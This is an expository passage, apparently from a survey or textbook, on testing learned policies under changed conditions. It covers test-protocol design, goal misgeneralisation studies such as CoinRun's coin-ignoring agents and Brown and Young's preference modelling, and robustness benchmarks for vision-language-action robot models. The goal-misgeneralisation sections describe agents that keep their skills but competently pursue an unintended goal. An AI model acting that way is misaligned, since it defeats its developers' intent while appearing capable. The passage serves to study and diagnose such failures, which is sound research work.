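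The LIBERO-Plus comparison has a milder form of this problem. Yu and colleagues tried five training targets for each of two networks, presented the best scorer on the test benchmarks as the main result, and describe no separate validation set. For the network behind the camera result, all five versions beat the baseline's 65.3%, with scores from 69.7% to 80.0%, so selection cannot explain the whole advantage. For the other network, scores ranged from 44.6% to 64.5% against a baseline of 55.3%, and two of the five versions fell below the baseline. The reported lead of 9.2 points is for the best version. The published intervals do not account for this selection, and retraining the winning version on the same tasks does not correct for it.

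The following protocol keeps a test shift out of the design process:

1. Before training, divide the conditions into training conditions, validation shifts and test shifts. If the claim concerns kinds of change nobody prepared for, the validation and test shifts must differ in kind, for example lighting for validation and camera position for the test. With new camera positions in both, the test shows only how well the policy copes with more changes of a familiar kind.
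2. Write down the main measure, the number of training runs, contexts and episodes, and the rule for stopping.
3. Give every method the same budget for tuning, and choose all settings and checkpoints on the training conditions and validation shifts alone. Using the last checkpoint is also acceptable if the designer commits to it in advance.
4. Freeze the policies and run the test once, with all training runs of every method, including the bad ones.
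5. If anybody changes a policy after seeing the test results, treat those test shifts as validation shifts from then on, and prepare new ones for the next test.

The fifth rule is the most demanding, and a public benchmark can hardly enforce it. Hundreds of teams may tune their methods on the same published shifts after reading which ideas scored well for other teams. Organisers can slow this down by keeping some shifts private and limiting how often a team may submit a policy.

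## Telling a missing skill from a shortcut or a wrong goal

A fair test with a precise score can show that a policy fails under changed conditions, but not why. Suppose the mug-fetching robot trained in kitchens where the mug always stood on a blue mat by the window. In the test kitchen, the mug is on the counter, the mat is gone and a stool blocks the usual route. The robot fails to bring the mug to the table and scores zero. It may lack the skill to get around the stool. It may have used the mat as a shortcut, closing its gripper whenever the mat was underneath. Or it may have learned the wrong goal and be heading for the window, because going there always earned a reward in training.

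| Explanation | Behaviour in the test kitchen | Follow-up test | Result that supports the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing skill | Heads for the mug and gets stuck at the stool | Return the mug and mat to the window but leave the stool | The robot still gets stuck |
| Shortcut | Reaches the mug but never closes its gripper | Put the mat under the mug on the counter | The robot picks up the mug |
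| Wrong goal | Gets around the stool, passes the mug and stops at the window | Rearrange the furniture again | The robot finds a new route to the window |

*Goal misgeneralisation* is a failure in which an agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with a missing skill in a single agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When its view was flipped upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map. When the expert was replaced with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully past the obstacles and was penalised repeatedly, although it could observe its past rewards. Standing still or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1. A score far below that of random behaviour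 therefore suggests that an agent is still competent but is pursuing something else.

Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent is capable of the intended task in the new setting. They provisionally call an agent capable if a little further training or a better prompt would let it do the task well. They define a goal as any task that the agent's behaviour can be viewed as performing well, whether or not the network represents that task internally.

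The boundary between a shortcut and a wrong goal is less clear. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, distinguish the two by whether the shortcut is in the policy or in the reward function. But Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, apply the term "goal misgeneralisation" to the Pong agents' reliance on the opponent's paddle, though "shortcut" describes it at least as well. Flexibility is a useful criterion, because a robot that finds new routes to the window is doing more than repeating a practised response to a cue.

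Some shortcuts arise from the agent's own behaviour. If a robot always takes the same route, the number of steps since the start predicts where it is, so the robot can learn to turn after forty steps without looking. *Bad Habits* (2023) calls this *policy confounding*, because the policy helps to create the misleading correlation. *Breaking Habits* (2025) points out that such habits work only on the agent's usual trajectories. A tester can expose them without changing the environment by starting the robot off its usual route.

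### The coin that moved

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave what they describe as the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. The best known uses CoinRun, a platform game designed to test agents on held-out levels. Their agents trained on 100,000 levels that all had the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In the test, the coin was at a random accessible place. The agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

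Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on 50,000 *CoinRun* test levels, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude policy that switched at random between three rightward moves got it in 55.50%, because the coin lies on the way in many levels. The agent's score is therefore weak evidence of partial success. Armstrong and colleagues think its small advantage probably came from its skill at staying alive. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

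Many of the misses were avoidable, since a modified agent that practised on the test levels with an estimate of the intended reward got the coin in 71.70% of them. That agent used a proprietary method from the company behind the paper, so the result deserves some caution. The percentages also differ considerably from those of Langosco and colleagues, who used a different baseline, an estimate of how often a policy that treats the coin as invisible would miss it. Even agents that had never trained with a moved coin missed it less often than this estimate, so the coin may have influenced them somewhat.

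Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin in some training levels. When they moved it in 2% of levels, agents ran past the coin much less often in the test, and moving it in more levels helped further. Varying the target's position within a small area was less effective. In a maze game, they placed cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner, and the agent kept using the location as a guide until that region was quite large.

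### Why the training reward could not separate the goals

Let $R$ be a reward for reaching the coin and $R'$ a reward for reaching the end of the level. In the original training levels, an agent that does one also does the other. If $J$ is the average return over those levels, then

$$J_R(\pi) = J_{R'}(\pi) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi$$

The learning algorithm adjusts the policy according to the rewards it earns, and these are the same in training whether the agent pursues the intended goal or a substitute. Training on more levels of the same kind would not help, nor would choosing the agent with the highest training score. Which goal the agent learns then depends on the network and the learning algorithm. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitutes that involve simpler features or offer more frequent rewards than the intended goal.

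The same ambiguity occurs outside games. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes an agent that learns to predict whether code is correct. If all its training labels are correct, it may learn to predict the truth or to predict what a human engineer would say. Both rules score perfectly in training but can give different answers on adversarial code.

Even if some training levels separate the goals, they may have little effect on the average return. If a share $\alpha$ of levels separates them and returns lie between 0 and 1, a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere falls short of the best average return by at most $\alpha$. With moved coins in 2% of levels, the shortfall is at most 0.02, so a training run that stops within 0.02 of the optimum could still produce such a policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this can happen, though Langosco and colleagues'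 agents did learn from the 2% of levels with moved coins.

Shah and colleagues give an example in which training included evidence against the wrong goal, but the evidence had too little effect. In a grid world, an agent earned reward for apples and lost it when monsters caught it. It could also pick up shields, which protected it but earned no reward. One agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always around. In episodes of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps, which included stretches without monsters, behaved almost identically to the one trained on 200.

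Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on the levels where the current policy has the most *regret*, the shortfall from the best possible return on that level. A policy that ignores the coin has high regret wherever the coin has moved, so training would concentrate on those levels. In their grid-world experiments, policies trained with methods of this type misgeneralised less than policies trained on randomly drawn levels, but the methods did not always succeed. This approach requires a simulator that can produce the separating levels and a reward that is correct in them.

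### The influence of earlier goals

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) investigates what an agent pursues in new situations after training on one goal and then another. The agents moved through 8-by-8 mazes towards a goal object that was black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, diamond, plus or ring. Twelve agents trained on one goal each. Copies of each then trained on one of eight red or black goals, which added 96 two-stage agents. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. For part of the analysis, Brown and Young also trained 190 agents with a distractor object in some mazes, for a total of 298 agents.

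In the tests, each maze contained two objects. Brown and Young recorded which one the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. They added green objects and two new shapes, so there were 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, and each agent played 100 episodes with every pair. Training never rewarded most of these choices, so the agents could have chosen erratically. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the agent prefers object A to object B with probability

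$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}_A - \text{score}_B)}}$$

The scores were fitted to three quarters of the pairs, then used to predict which object the agent would reach more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right for 89.7% of these remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Crosses had the most influence, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the least. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

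Agents also kept preferences from earlier goals. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, that feature had more influence on the agent's preferences, and the second goal's other feature had less. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Reversing the order of the goals could change the result considerably, but only when they shared a feature.

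### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young's method, *latent policy gradients*, predicts these preferences by simulating training with ten numbers instead of the network's 4.8 million parameters. An object's value $v$ is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. In a maze with objects $a$ and $b$, the predicted probability of reaching $a$ first is

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{v_a}}{e^{v_a} + e^{v_b} + 1}$$

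where the 1 stands for reaching neither. Each simulated training stage raises the value of the goal towards a fixed level, $1/\tau$, and more salient features receive more of the increase. Without distractors, and leaving out the influence of features on one another, the value of each feature $i$ of the goal rises over a completed stage by

$$\Delta u_i = \left(\frac{1}{\tau} - v_{\text{goal}}\right)\frac{k_i}{\sum_{j} k_j}$$

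Here $v_{\text{goal}}$ is the goal's value before the stage, $k_i$ is the salience of feature $i$, and the sum covers the goal's two features. Brown and Young's fitted values are about 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds, with $1/\tau$ at about 1.43. If every feature starts at zero, the simplified rule gives these values:

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0 |
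| Red diamond | 0.81 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.02 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.02 | 0.95 | 0.41 |

After training on the red diamond, the agent already goes to red objects, so the red cross starts with a value of 0.81 and the agent has less to learn about its shape. The value of crosses ends up at 0.41 instead of 0.95. The value of diamonds stays at 0.63 because nothing in the second stage reduces it. Brown and Young note that this resembles *blocking*, an effect in animal conditioning.

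The full method has 57 fitted parameters, shared by all 298 agents. The table compares it with simpler predictors using the KL divergence, which measures how much the predicted frequencies differ from the observed ones and is 0 for a perfect prediction.

| Predictor | Training sequences held out from fitting | Two-stage agents, after fitting on one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 |
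| Same model, order of stages ignored | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Same model, last stage only | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Predictions from the last stage alone are much worse, so the earlier stage clearly matters. The order of the stages adds little on average, but it matters for some pairs of goals.

Brown and Young also report that the method identifies the preferred object in 87.7% of clear cases. They calculated this figure on the same data they used to fit the parameters, and it falls to 79.0% when they consider only episodes where the agent reached one of the objects. The method therefore predicts preferences well, but 87.7% overstates its reliability.

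The experiment used one learning algorithm, one network design and one kind of maze, and each agent trained from a single random seed. Brown and Young argue that the large number of related training sequences partly makes up for the single seed, but other experiments have found large differences between seeds.

### A diagnostic procedure

To diagnose a failure, a tester should first list the cues that occurred together in training, then separate them one at a time. In the kitchen, the mug, the mat and the window always occurred together, so the tester moves the mug alone, then the mat alone, then both to a new place. Changing all the cues at once would show only that at least one of them mattered. Changing the instruction while keeping the scene the same can likewise reveal a robot that ignores its instructions. Delfosse and colleagues point out that maps of the pixels that influence a policy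 cannot replace such tests, because they do not show how the policy uses the objects they highlight.

A single test often leaves several possible explanations for an agent's behaviour. After the coin test, the CoinRun agent might have been seeking the end wall or simply moving right. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent reached it 114 times and ran through it every time, which supports the second explanation.

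The tester should record what the agent reaches as well as its reward, and measure its competence separately. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, did this in a small maze with two objects. They measured competence by the number of steps to reach either object (about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for a random one) and preference by which object the agent reached first. To allow for accidents, they made one object invisible and found that an agent still stepped on it about 20% of the time on the way to the other. They therefore treated a choice rate of 80% as a full preference.

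Finally, the tester should compare several training runs that score equally well in training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which looked like a preference for colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seeds. Most also preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the line was green, many preferred the line while others still preferred the gem, and most remained competent.

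The proposed explanation is that the agents receive images as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green. An agent that learned to detect the yellow line in the green channel will also go to a green line. Which channel it uses depends on the random seed. In a simpler version with black backgrounds, an agent's choice between red and green lines accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line, so other influences remained.

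Rare preferences are hard to find with a few training runs. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. If one run in 512 produces such an agent, a tester with ten runs has about a 2% chance of seeing one.

### Whether "goal" adds anything

One objection to describing agents as having goals is that a list of learned correlations describes them completely, and the word "goal" adds only a suggestion of intention. The role of colour channels supports this objection. "The agent wants the yellow gem" may be a misleading way to say that its network responds to the red channel. The CoinRun agent also had no single consistent goal. Its learning algorithm trains a policy together with a *critic*, which estimates future reward. The critic gave the highest values beside the end wall, with or without a coin,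 but the policy moved the agent straight through the wall.

Describing a policy as pursuing a goal can predict its behaviour across many tests, whereas a list of responses would have to cover each test separately. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a measure based on how well the pursuit of a given objective predicts what a policy does. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition similarly compares how well an agent's path is explained by the pursuit of some objective and by fixed responses to whatever is directly in front of it. In a grid world, the comparison gave a probability of more than 99.9% that an agent heading for the old goal location was pursuing an objective, and about 7% for one that mostly wandered at random. Langosco and colleagues had constructed these paths by hand to represent the two kinds of failure, and they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes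 impractical in larger environments.

A goal adds little to a description of the CoinRun agent, because "moves right and avoids obstacles" already covers nearly all of its behaviour. It adds more for the maze agent that trained with the cheese in the upper right corner, because the moves that lead there differ from maze to maze, while "goes to the upper right corner" covers them all. In Brown and Young's study, 24 scores per agent were enough to predict most of the choices not used to fit them. These scores summarise learned responses to colours and shapes, so an agent can have goals in this sense and still be fully describable in terms of correlations.

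A tester who attributes a goal to an agent should therefore use it to predict the next test's result before running the test. If the robot seems to be seeking the window, it should still go to the window in a kitchen where the window is on a different wall. If it goes to the window's old position instead, "seeks the window" was the wrong description, even though it fitted every earlier result.

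## Tests of robot manipulation policies

Many current robot policies are *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang et al., 2025) tests ten of them and describes how they work. OpenVLA starts from a network that already links images to text. An image encoder turns the camera image into a list of vectors, and a language model with 7 billion parameters processes these with the instruction and predicts a movement. It can do this much as it would predict words, because each dimension of a movement is divided into 256 intervals, each with its own token. OpenVLA was trained on more than 970,000 recorded robot trajectories, and users fine-tune it on demonstrations of their own tasks. Another model, π0, uses a second, smaller network to produce a short sequence of continuous movements instead of tokens.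 Both models learn by imitation, so they can drift into states that no demonstration covered.

### One change to "put carrot on plate"

A *perturbation suite* starts from a base task that the policy can already do. The designer changes one factor, such as the colour of the plate, and records what the change affects. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) calls a change *visual* if the initial camera images differ, *semantic* if the instruction differs, and *behavioural* if an expert would have to move differently. A change can have one or more of these effects, which gives seven categories. The taxonomy, STAR-Gen, divides these categories into 22 axes.

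| What changes | Axes | Example for "put carrot on plate" |
|---|---|---|
| Image | image quality and lighting; scene appearance; object appearance; viewpoint | an orange plate |
| Instruction | object properties; rephrasing; location relative to other objects; human uses of objects; general knowledge | "put the orange object on the plate" |
| Behaviour | hidden properties of the object; hidden properties of the scene | a heavier carrot that looks the same |
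| Image and behaviour | object position; obstacles and surface height; object size and shape; robot body; mirrored movement with the other arm | a carrot further from the robot |
| Instruction and behaviour | manner of movement; new destination; another object in the scene; new action | "put carrot in sink" |
| Image and instruction | new property that the instruction names | a purple carrot, if the instruction gives the colour |
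| All three | new object | "put ball on plate" |

These labels describe how a change affects the policy, whereas Wibowo and colleagues' five-part taxonomy names the mechanism that changed. The labels help in judging whether a test is fair. If only the required behaviour changes, the policy cannot detect the change from a single image, so it may fail with a heavier carrot because it lacks information.

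Gao and colleagues consider the seven categories exhaustive for policies that use images and instructions, but they chose the axes by judgement. The 22 axes do not explicitly include the robot's starting pose, which was one of the hardest changes for policies to handle in simulation.

### Results on real robots

For their first case study, Gao and colleagues copied a sink scene from Bridge V2, a public dataset of robot demonstrations. The four base tasks were to put a carrot on a plate, put a knife on a plate, flip a pot upright and put a plate in the sink. The carrot and knife tasks started from the same scene, as did the pot and plate tasks, so a policy had to use the instruction to identify its task. The team fine-tuned three models on demonstrations of the base tasks, then tested them on 55 changes to those tasks along 13 axes. They ran five trials per condition for each model, or 885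 in total, including trials of the unchanged tasks. The table gives the published counts summed by axis. The π0 model is a third-party reimplementation.

| Change | OpenVLA | MiniVLA | π0 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14/20 | 19/20 | 18/20 | 85% |
| Scene appearance | 19/40 | 23/40 | 27/40 | 58% |
| Object appearance | 8/15 | 12/15 | 11/15 | 69% |
| Camera viewpoint | 0/20 | 3/20 | 5/20 | 13% |
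| Instruction names a property | 8/20 | 3/20 | 3/20 | 23% |
| Instruction rephrased | 6/20 | 11/20 | 11/20 | 47% |
| Instruction names a location | 2/20 | 1/20 | 8/20 | 18% |
| General knowledge or typo | 4/20 | 1/20 | 4/20 | 15% |
| Object position | 19/40 | 22/40 | 22/40 | 53% |
| Surface height | 13/20 | 7/20 | 17/20 | 62% |
| Object size or shape | 4/20 | 3/20 | 7/20 | 23% |
| New destination | 5/10 | 5/10 | 3/10 | 43% |
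| New action | 1/10 | 2/10 | 0/10 | 10% |
| New object | 4/20 | 3/20 | 4/20 | 18% |

On the four purely semantic axes, the models succeeded in 62 of 240 trials (26%), although the scene and the required movements were unchanged. Gao and colleagues conclude that starting from a language model is not enough to make a robot policy generalise to new instructions.

The weakness varied widely between tasks, however. When the instruction used "lift" and "place" instead of the original verb, the models succeeded in 25 of 30 trials with the carrot and knife but in only 3 of 30 with the pot and plate. With the original instruction for putting the plate in the sink, they succeeded in 11 of 15 trials, but they failed all 60 trials with reworded versions. One of those versions, meant as a typo, appears in the paper as "put plait on plate". Unless that is a misprint, it changed the destination as well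 as the spelling.

The detailed counts also cast doubt on one of the paper's conclusions. Gao and colleagues report that a larger and more varied robot dataset raised OpenVLA's success from 22% to 48% when both image and behaviour changed. But after fine-tuning on the test scene, the model trained only on Bridge V2 succeeded in 17 of 40 such trials, and the model trained on the larger dataset succeeded in 19. Before that fine-tuning, the second model succeeded in 9 of the 40, which matches the reported 22%, so the published difference probably measures the effect of fine-tuning. The larger dataset seemed to help with visual changes (21 successes against 12) and semantic ones (22 against 15).

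The second case study used ALOHA 2, a robot with two arms, for longer tasks such as folding a dress. The study had 390 trials, with 17 base tasks and 68 changes on seven axes. Gemini Robotics On-Device, a proprietary VLA, consistently made more progress on the tasks than a reimplementation of π0 and a policy without a large language model. It could also follow instructions translated into another language, which the other two almost entirely failed to do. The two studies had more than 1,600 trials on 14 axes, including further trials that compared model designs.

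### Why LIBERO scores were so high

LIBERO, a simulated benchmark from 2023, has four suites of ten tasks, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. By 2025, many VLAs succeeded in more than 90% of its tests. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) points out that the test tasks use the same instructions, objects, backgrounds and success rules as the training tasks. Only the objects' starting positions vary, by amounts too small to see. A policy could therefore do very well by memorising one path per task.

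The LIBERO-PRO suite changes the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task or the surroundings. Its headline result is that models that scored above 90% on LIBERO fell to 0.0%. In *From Pixels to Actions*, Fan, Diao and colleagues (2026) list success rates for four of these changes, including results for their own model, NEO-VLA.

| Model | Object appearance | Object position | Reworded instruction | New task |
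|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 93.0 | 0.0 | 97.3 | 0.0 |
| π0 | 90.5 | 0.0 | 90.5 | 0.0 |
| π0.5 | 96.0 | 20.8 | 95.8 | 0.8 |
| X-VLA | 79.0 | 0.8 | 96.8 | 6.8 |
| NEO-VLA | 84.3 | 3.0 | 98.0 | 6.3 |

The scores of zero are from tests with moved objects or new tasks. Fan and colleagues also report only 76.5% for OpenVLA on the unaltered LIBERO tasks, so the scores of 93.0% and 97.3% here are probably for a different version of the model.

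Moving an object preserves the task, because the instruction and the success rule stay the same and the robot only has to reach somewhere else. Zhou and colleagues found that OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once the object was more than 0.2 units from its usual place, and that π0.5 did so beyond about 0.4 units. The arm moved towards the object's usual place, and grasped there even when the team had removed the object. This is strong evidence that the policies had learned the usual position as a shortcut instead of learning to locate the object.

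The new-task condition deliberately changes the goal, and its fairness is less clear. In the paper's formula, the success rule changes but the instruction does not, which would be an unannounced change of reward that no policy could detect. But elsewhere the paper groups task changes with changes of instruction, so the formula is probably a mistake. If the instruction names the new goal, the test is fair, and failure means the policy did not follow the instruction.

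A nonsense instruction such as "xxx" barely changed the robot's path either. This is weaker evidence of a fault, because there is no defined correct response to such an instruction. When each training scene is paired with a single task, the scene already identifies the task, so training does little to make a policy use the instruction. Another test combined two familiar instructions, placing a bowl on the stove and then turning the stove on. The model could do each task alone but consistently failed at the combination, which also required a longer sequence of actions.

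### Seven kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus

Fei and colleagues built a much larger benchmark from the same 40 LIBERO tasks. They changed the camera, the robot's starting pose, the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image quality or the layout of objects. For each of the seven dimensions, they generated 500 variants per LIBERO suite, or 14,000 in all. They removed variants that all or most of their models could solve and balanced the rest, which left 10,030 tasks. The total score therefore depends on which variants were difficult for the 2025 models, and does not estimate success in a typical home.

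In the tests before this filtering, changing the camera or the robot's starting pose lowered success rates the most. OpenVLA-OFT, an improved OpenVLA with a second camera on the robot's wrist, fell from 97.1% to 59.7% when the camera changed and to 37.2% when the starting pose changed. π0 fell from 94.2% to 15.8% and 6.6% respectively. Some of the camera changes double the camera's distance from the scene or move it around the scene by tens of degrees, though Fei and colleagues call these perturbations modest.

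The camera changes affected only the main camera, so a policy with a wrist camera kept one familiar view. Under these changes, a version of OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist camera scored 16.8%, compared with 59.7% for the standard version. The wrist view also explains some of the robustness to lighting. With the main image completely black, three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of tasks, but with both images black they almost always failed.

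Reworded instructions reduced success by only 25 percentage points on average, and Fei and colleagues suspected that the models were not using them. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the Object suite without an instruction. When the instruction asked for tomato sauce instead of the usual object, success fell to nearly zero, and the robot generally still picked up the usual object. The paper's claim that models tend to ignore instructions completely is too broad, because removing the instruction hurt performance on the Long suite and rewording it lowered OpenVLA's success by almost 50 points.

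The real-robot trials gave different results on language because two tasks shared each starting scene, so the scene alone did not identify the task. When it does, a policy that ignores its instruction scores the same after the instruction is reworded. Testers should therefore make at least two tasks possible in the same scene before they treat stable scores as evidence that a policy understands its instructions.

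### Scores in late 2026

The table shows LIBERO-Plus success rates in per cent. The results for the first three models come from Fei and colleagues, and those for the last three come from Fan and colleagues. "Retrained" means that Fei and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on altered scenes.

| Change | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, retrained | π0.5 | Qwen-RobotManip | NEO-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
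| Camera | 13.8 | 56.4 | 92.8 | 78.4 | 87.2 | 94.5 |
| Starting pose | 6.0 | 31.9 | 30.3 | 73.6 | 75.5 | 72.6 |
| Instruction | 58.8 | 79.5 | 85.8 | 80.8 | 85.6 | 91.7 |
| Lighting | 85.0 | 88.7 | 94.9 | 96.2 | 96.6 | 96.2 |
| Background | 81.4 | 93.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 97.7 | 96.6 |
| Image noise | 79.0 | 75.8 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 97.7 | 96.9 |
| Layout | 68.9 | 74.2 | 77.6 | 84.5 | 87.3 | 82.4 |
| Total | 53.6 | 69.6 | 79.5 | 84.4 | 89.0 | 89.7 |

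Camera changes, once among the hardest, had very little effect on NEO-VLA's performance. Changed starting poses remained the weakest category for all three newer models in this table, but not for every model. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 96.2% for changed starting poses and 87.8% overall, but notes that its method does not solve viewpoint changes or large rearrangements of objects. The order of difficulty therefore depends on the model. The benefit of Yu and colleagues' training method also varied between networks. It helped most with changed cameras in one network and with changed starting poses in another. For changed starting poses in the second network, the method succeeded on 45 tasks that the baseline failed, and the baseline succeeded on 10 that the method failed.

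Fan and colleagues warn that simulator versions, camera setups, training data and test procedures differ between papers, so a gap of one or two points between models means little.

### Where the gains come from

Wider training data can greatly improve performance without a new method. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful trajectories from altered scenes. The resulting model succeeded in 92.8% of trials with changed cameras, compared with 55.6% for a version trained on all four original suites. The training cameras differed from the test cameras by only 5 degrees, so this test mostly measured performance close to the new training data. The new data included no changed starting poses, and success on tests with changed starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

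The difference comes from how the data was made. The original recorded movements were replayed in altered scenes, and the successful attempts were kept. This makes it easy to add training data when only the image (a purely visual change in STAR-Gen's terms) or the instruction changes, because the old movements are still correct. If the arm starts elsewhere, which is a behavioural change, the old movements no longer fit and new demonstrations are needed.

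Better methods can also help when the training data stay the same. In *PAIR*, Feng, Sun and Li (2026) trained the VLA-Adapter model to form an intermediate representation that links what it sees to the structure of expert movements. Trained only on the original LIBERO tasks, the model improved from 59.1% to 64.2% on LIBERO-Plus. It gained in all seven categories, most of all in cameras (8.1 points) and starting poses (7.8 points). The model had little room to improve on LIBERO itself, where it rose from 97.3% to 98.4%, so the improvement was easier to see on the altered tasks.

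NEO-VLA's high scores are harder to attribute to any one cause because it has a different network, was trained on about 9,900 hours of robot data, and receives the camera's lens parameters and orientation as inputs. If these inputs are updated when the camera moves, the policy has information that a policy with only images must infer.

Fan and colleagues ran a more controlled test of the effect of training data. They fine-tuned one model on robot actions alone and another on actions mixed with picture-and-text tasks, then tested both in randomised scenes from RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark. The actions-only model succeeded in 10.7% of trials, compared with 69.4% for the model trained on the mixture. One would also need the actions-only model's score in unaltered scenes to tell whether it had lost robustness in particular or skill in general.

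A third possible source of gains is that researchers develop their policies using the suite itself. LIBERO-Plus has become a common target since its publication in 2025. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added it to their tests in *See What Matters* after feedback from reviewers. *ROCKET* (2026) describes it as both a benchmark and a source of training demonstrations. When a paper reports fine-tuning on the "official demonstrations", readers need to know whether these are the original LIBERO recordings or the altered ones. Even a team that trains only on the originals may choose its network and settings based on LIBERO-Plus scores.

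Results on a second suite can show how far the gains extend. NEO-VLA scored 82.4% when LIBERO-Plus changed the layout but 3.0% when LIBERO-PRO moved the objects. π0.5 scored 84.5% and 20.8% respectively. The two tests differ in severity, and some LIBERO-Plus layouts only add objects and leave the target in place. Still, a high layout score does not mean that a policy can find an object wherever it is. The gains on LIBERO-Plus are real for the changes it contains, but the evidence that they reflect a general ability to adapt is weak.

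### Two changes at once

A kitchen can have a new camera position *and* poor lighting. Let $s_{00}$ be the success rate with no change, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ the rates with one change each, and $s_{11}$ the rate with both. Fei and colleagues' measure of interaction simplifies to

$$\Delta = \frac{s_{11}s_{00} - s_{10}s_{01}}{(s_{00}+s_{10}+s_{01}+s_{11})^2}$$

$\Delta$ is negative when success under both changes together is lower than the product of the two retentions would predict. OpenVLA-OFT, for instance, retained 61% of its original success rate with changed cameras and 38% with changed starting poses, which gives a product of 23%. Because its original success rate was close to 100%, $\Delta$ is negative if its success rate under both changes is below about 23%.

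Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials per condition, and found consistently negative values. They conclude that generalisation cannot be broken down into separate factors, which is a broad conclusion to draw from one model. A negative value can also have a simple cause. For example, a policy may rely on its wrist camera when the main camera moves, then fail if noise also spoils the wrist image.

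Gao and colleagues' real-robot trials do not show the same pattern. They combined two changes of instruction, two changes of appearance, or a new object position with a different surface height. For the three models in the table of real-robot results, multiplying retentions predicts about 38 successes in 90 trials, and the robots achieved 45. Each combination had only ten trials per model, so the trials could easily have missed a moderate interaction. None of the pairs combined changes from different categories, such as a moved camera and a reworded instruction.

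### From simulation to a real robot

A simulator can repeat a scene exactly and change one factor thousands of times, which is nearly impossible with real equipment. Gao and colleagues had to compare live images with the demonstrations periodically and readjust the scene. They changed the sink's colour by editing the camera images, and raised the robot instead of lowering the sink surface. Simulation is therefore useful for testing whether a policy relies on a cue such as an object's usual position. It is less useful for predicting real success rates, because the predictions also depend on how accurately the simulator reproduces friction, contact and sensor faults. None of LIBERO-Plus's seven dimensions changes an object's weight or friction.

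Papers that report both simulated and real tests provide only weak evidence that the two sets of results are related. PAIR's training method raised success over seven real tasks from 51.4% to 65.0% with OpenVLA-OFT as the base model, but its gain on the simulated benchmark LIBERO-Plus was for a different model, VLA-Adapter. Fan and colleagues tested three policies on three real tasks, with 20 trials per task for each policy. NEO-VLA succeeded in 42 of 60 trials and π0.5 in 37, a difference that could easily be due to chance. StarVLA succeeded in 3, although a somewhat larger version had scored 74.1% on LIBERO-Plus, about ten points below π0.5. Half of the trials used familiar conditions and half used new ones, but the published totals combine them, so they do not show how much each policy's performance fell when conditions changed.

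A direct check would apply the same changes to the same policies in simulation and on a robot, then compare the drop in performance for each change. The existing studies do agree that, for the VLAs of 2025, a moved camera was much harder than a new background, both in simulation and at the real sink.

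## Language-model agents with unknown training data

A vision-language-action model usually starts from a language model, so its success with a new instruction may be partly due to training text that the robot's testers have not examined. The problem is larger for agents that work entirely in text. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, an agent reads a description of what is in front of it and replies with commands such as "open fridge" or "take apple". The agent's policy is a language model trained in several stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it from the web. Developers then *fine-tune* it on written examples or by reinforcement learning in environments like ALFWorld.

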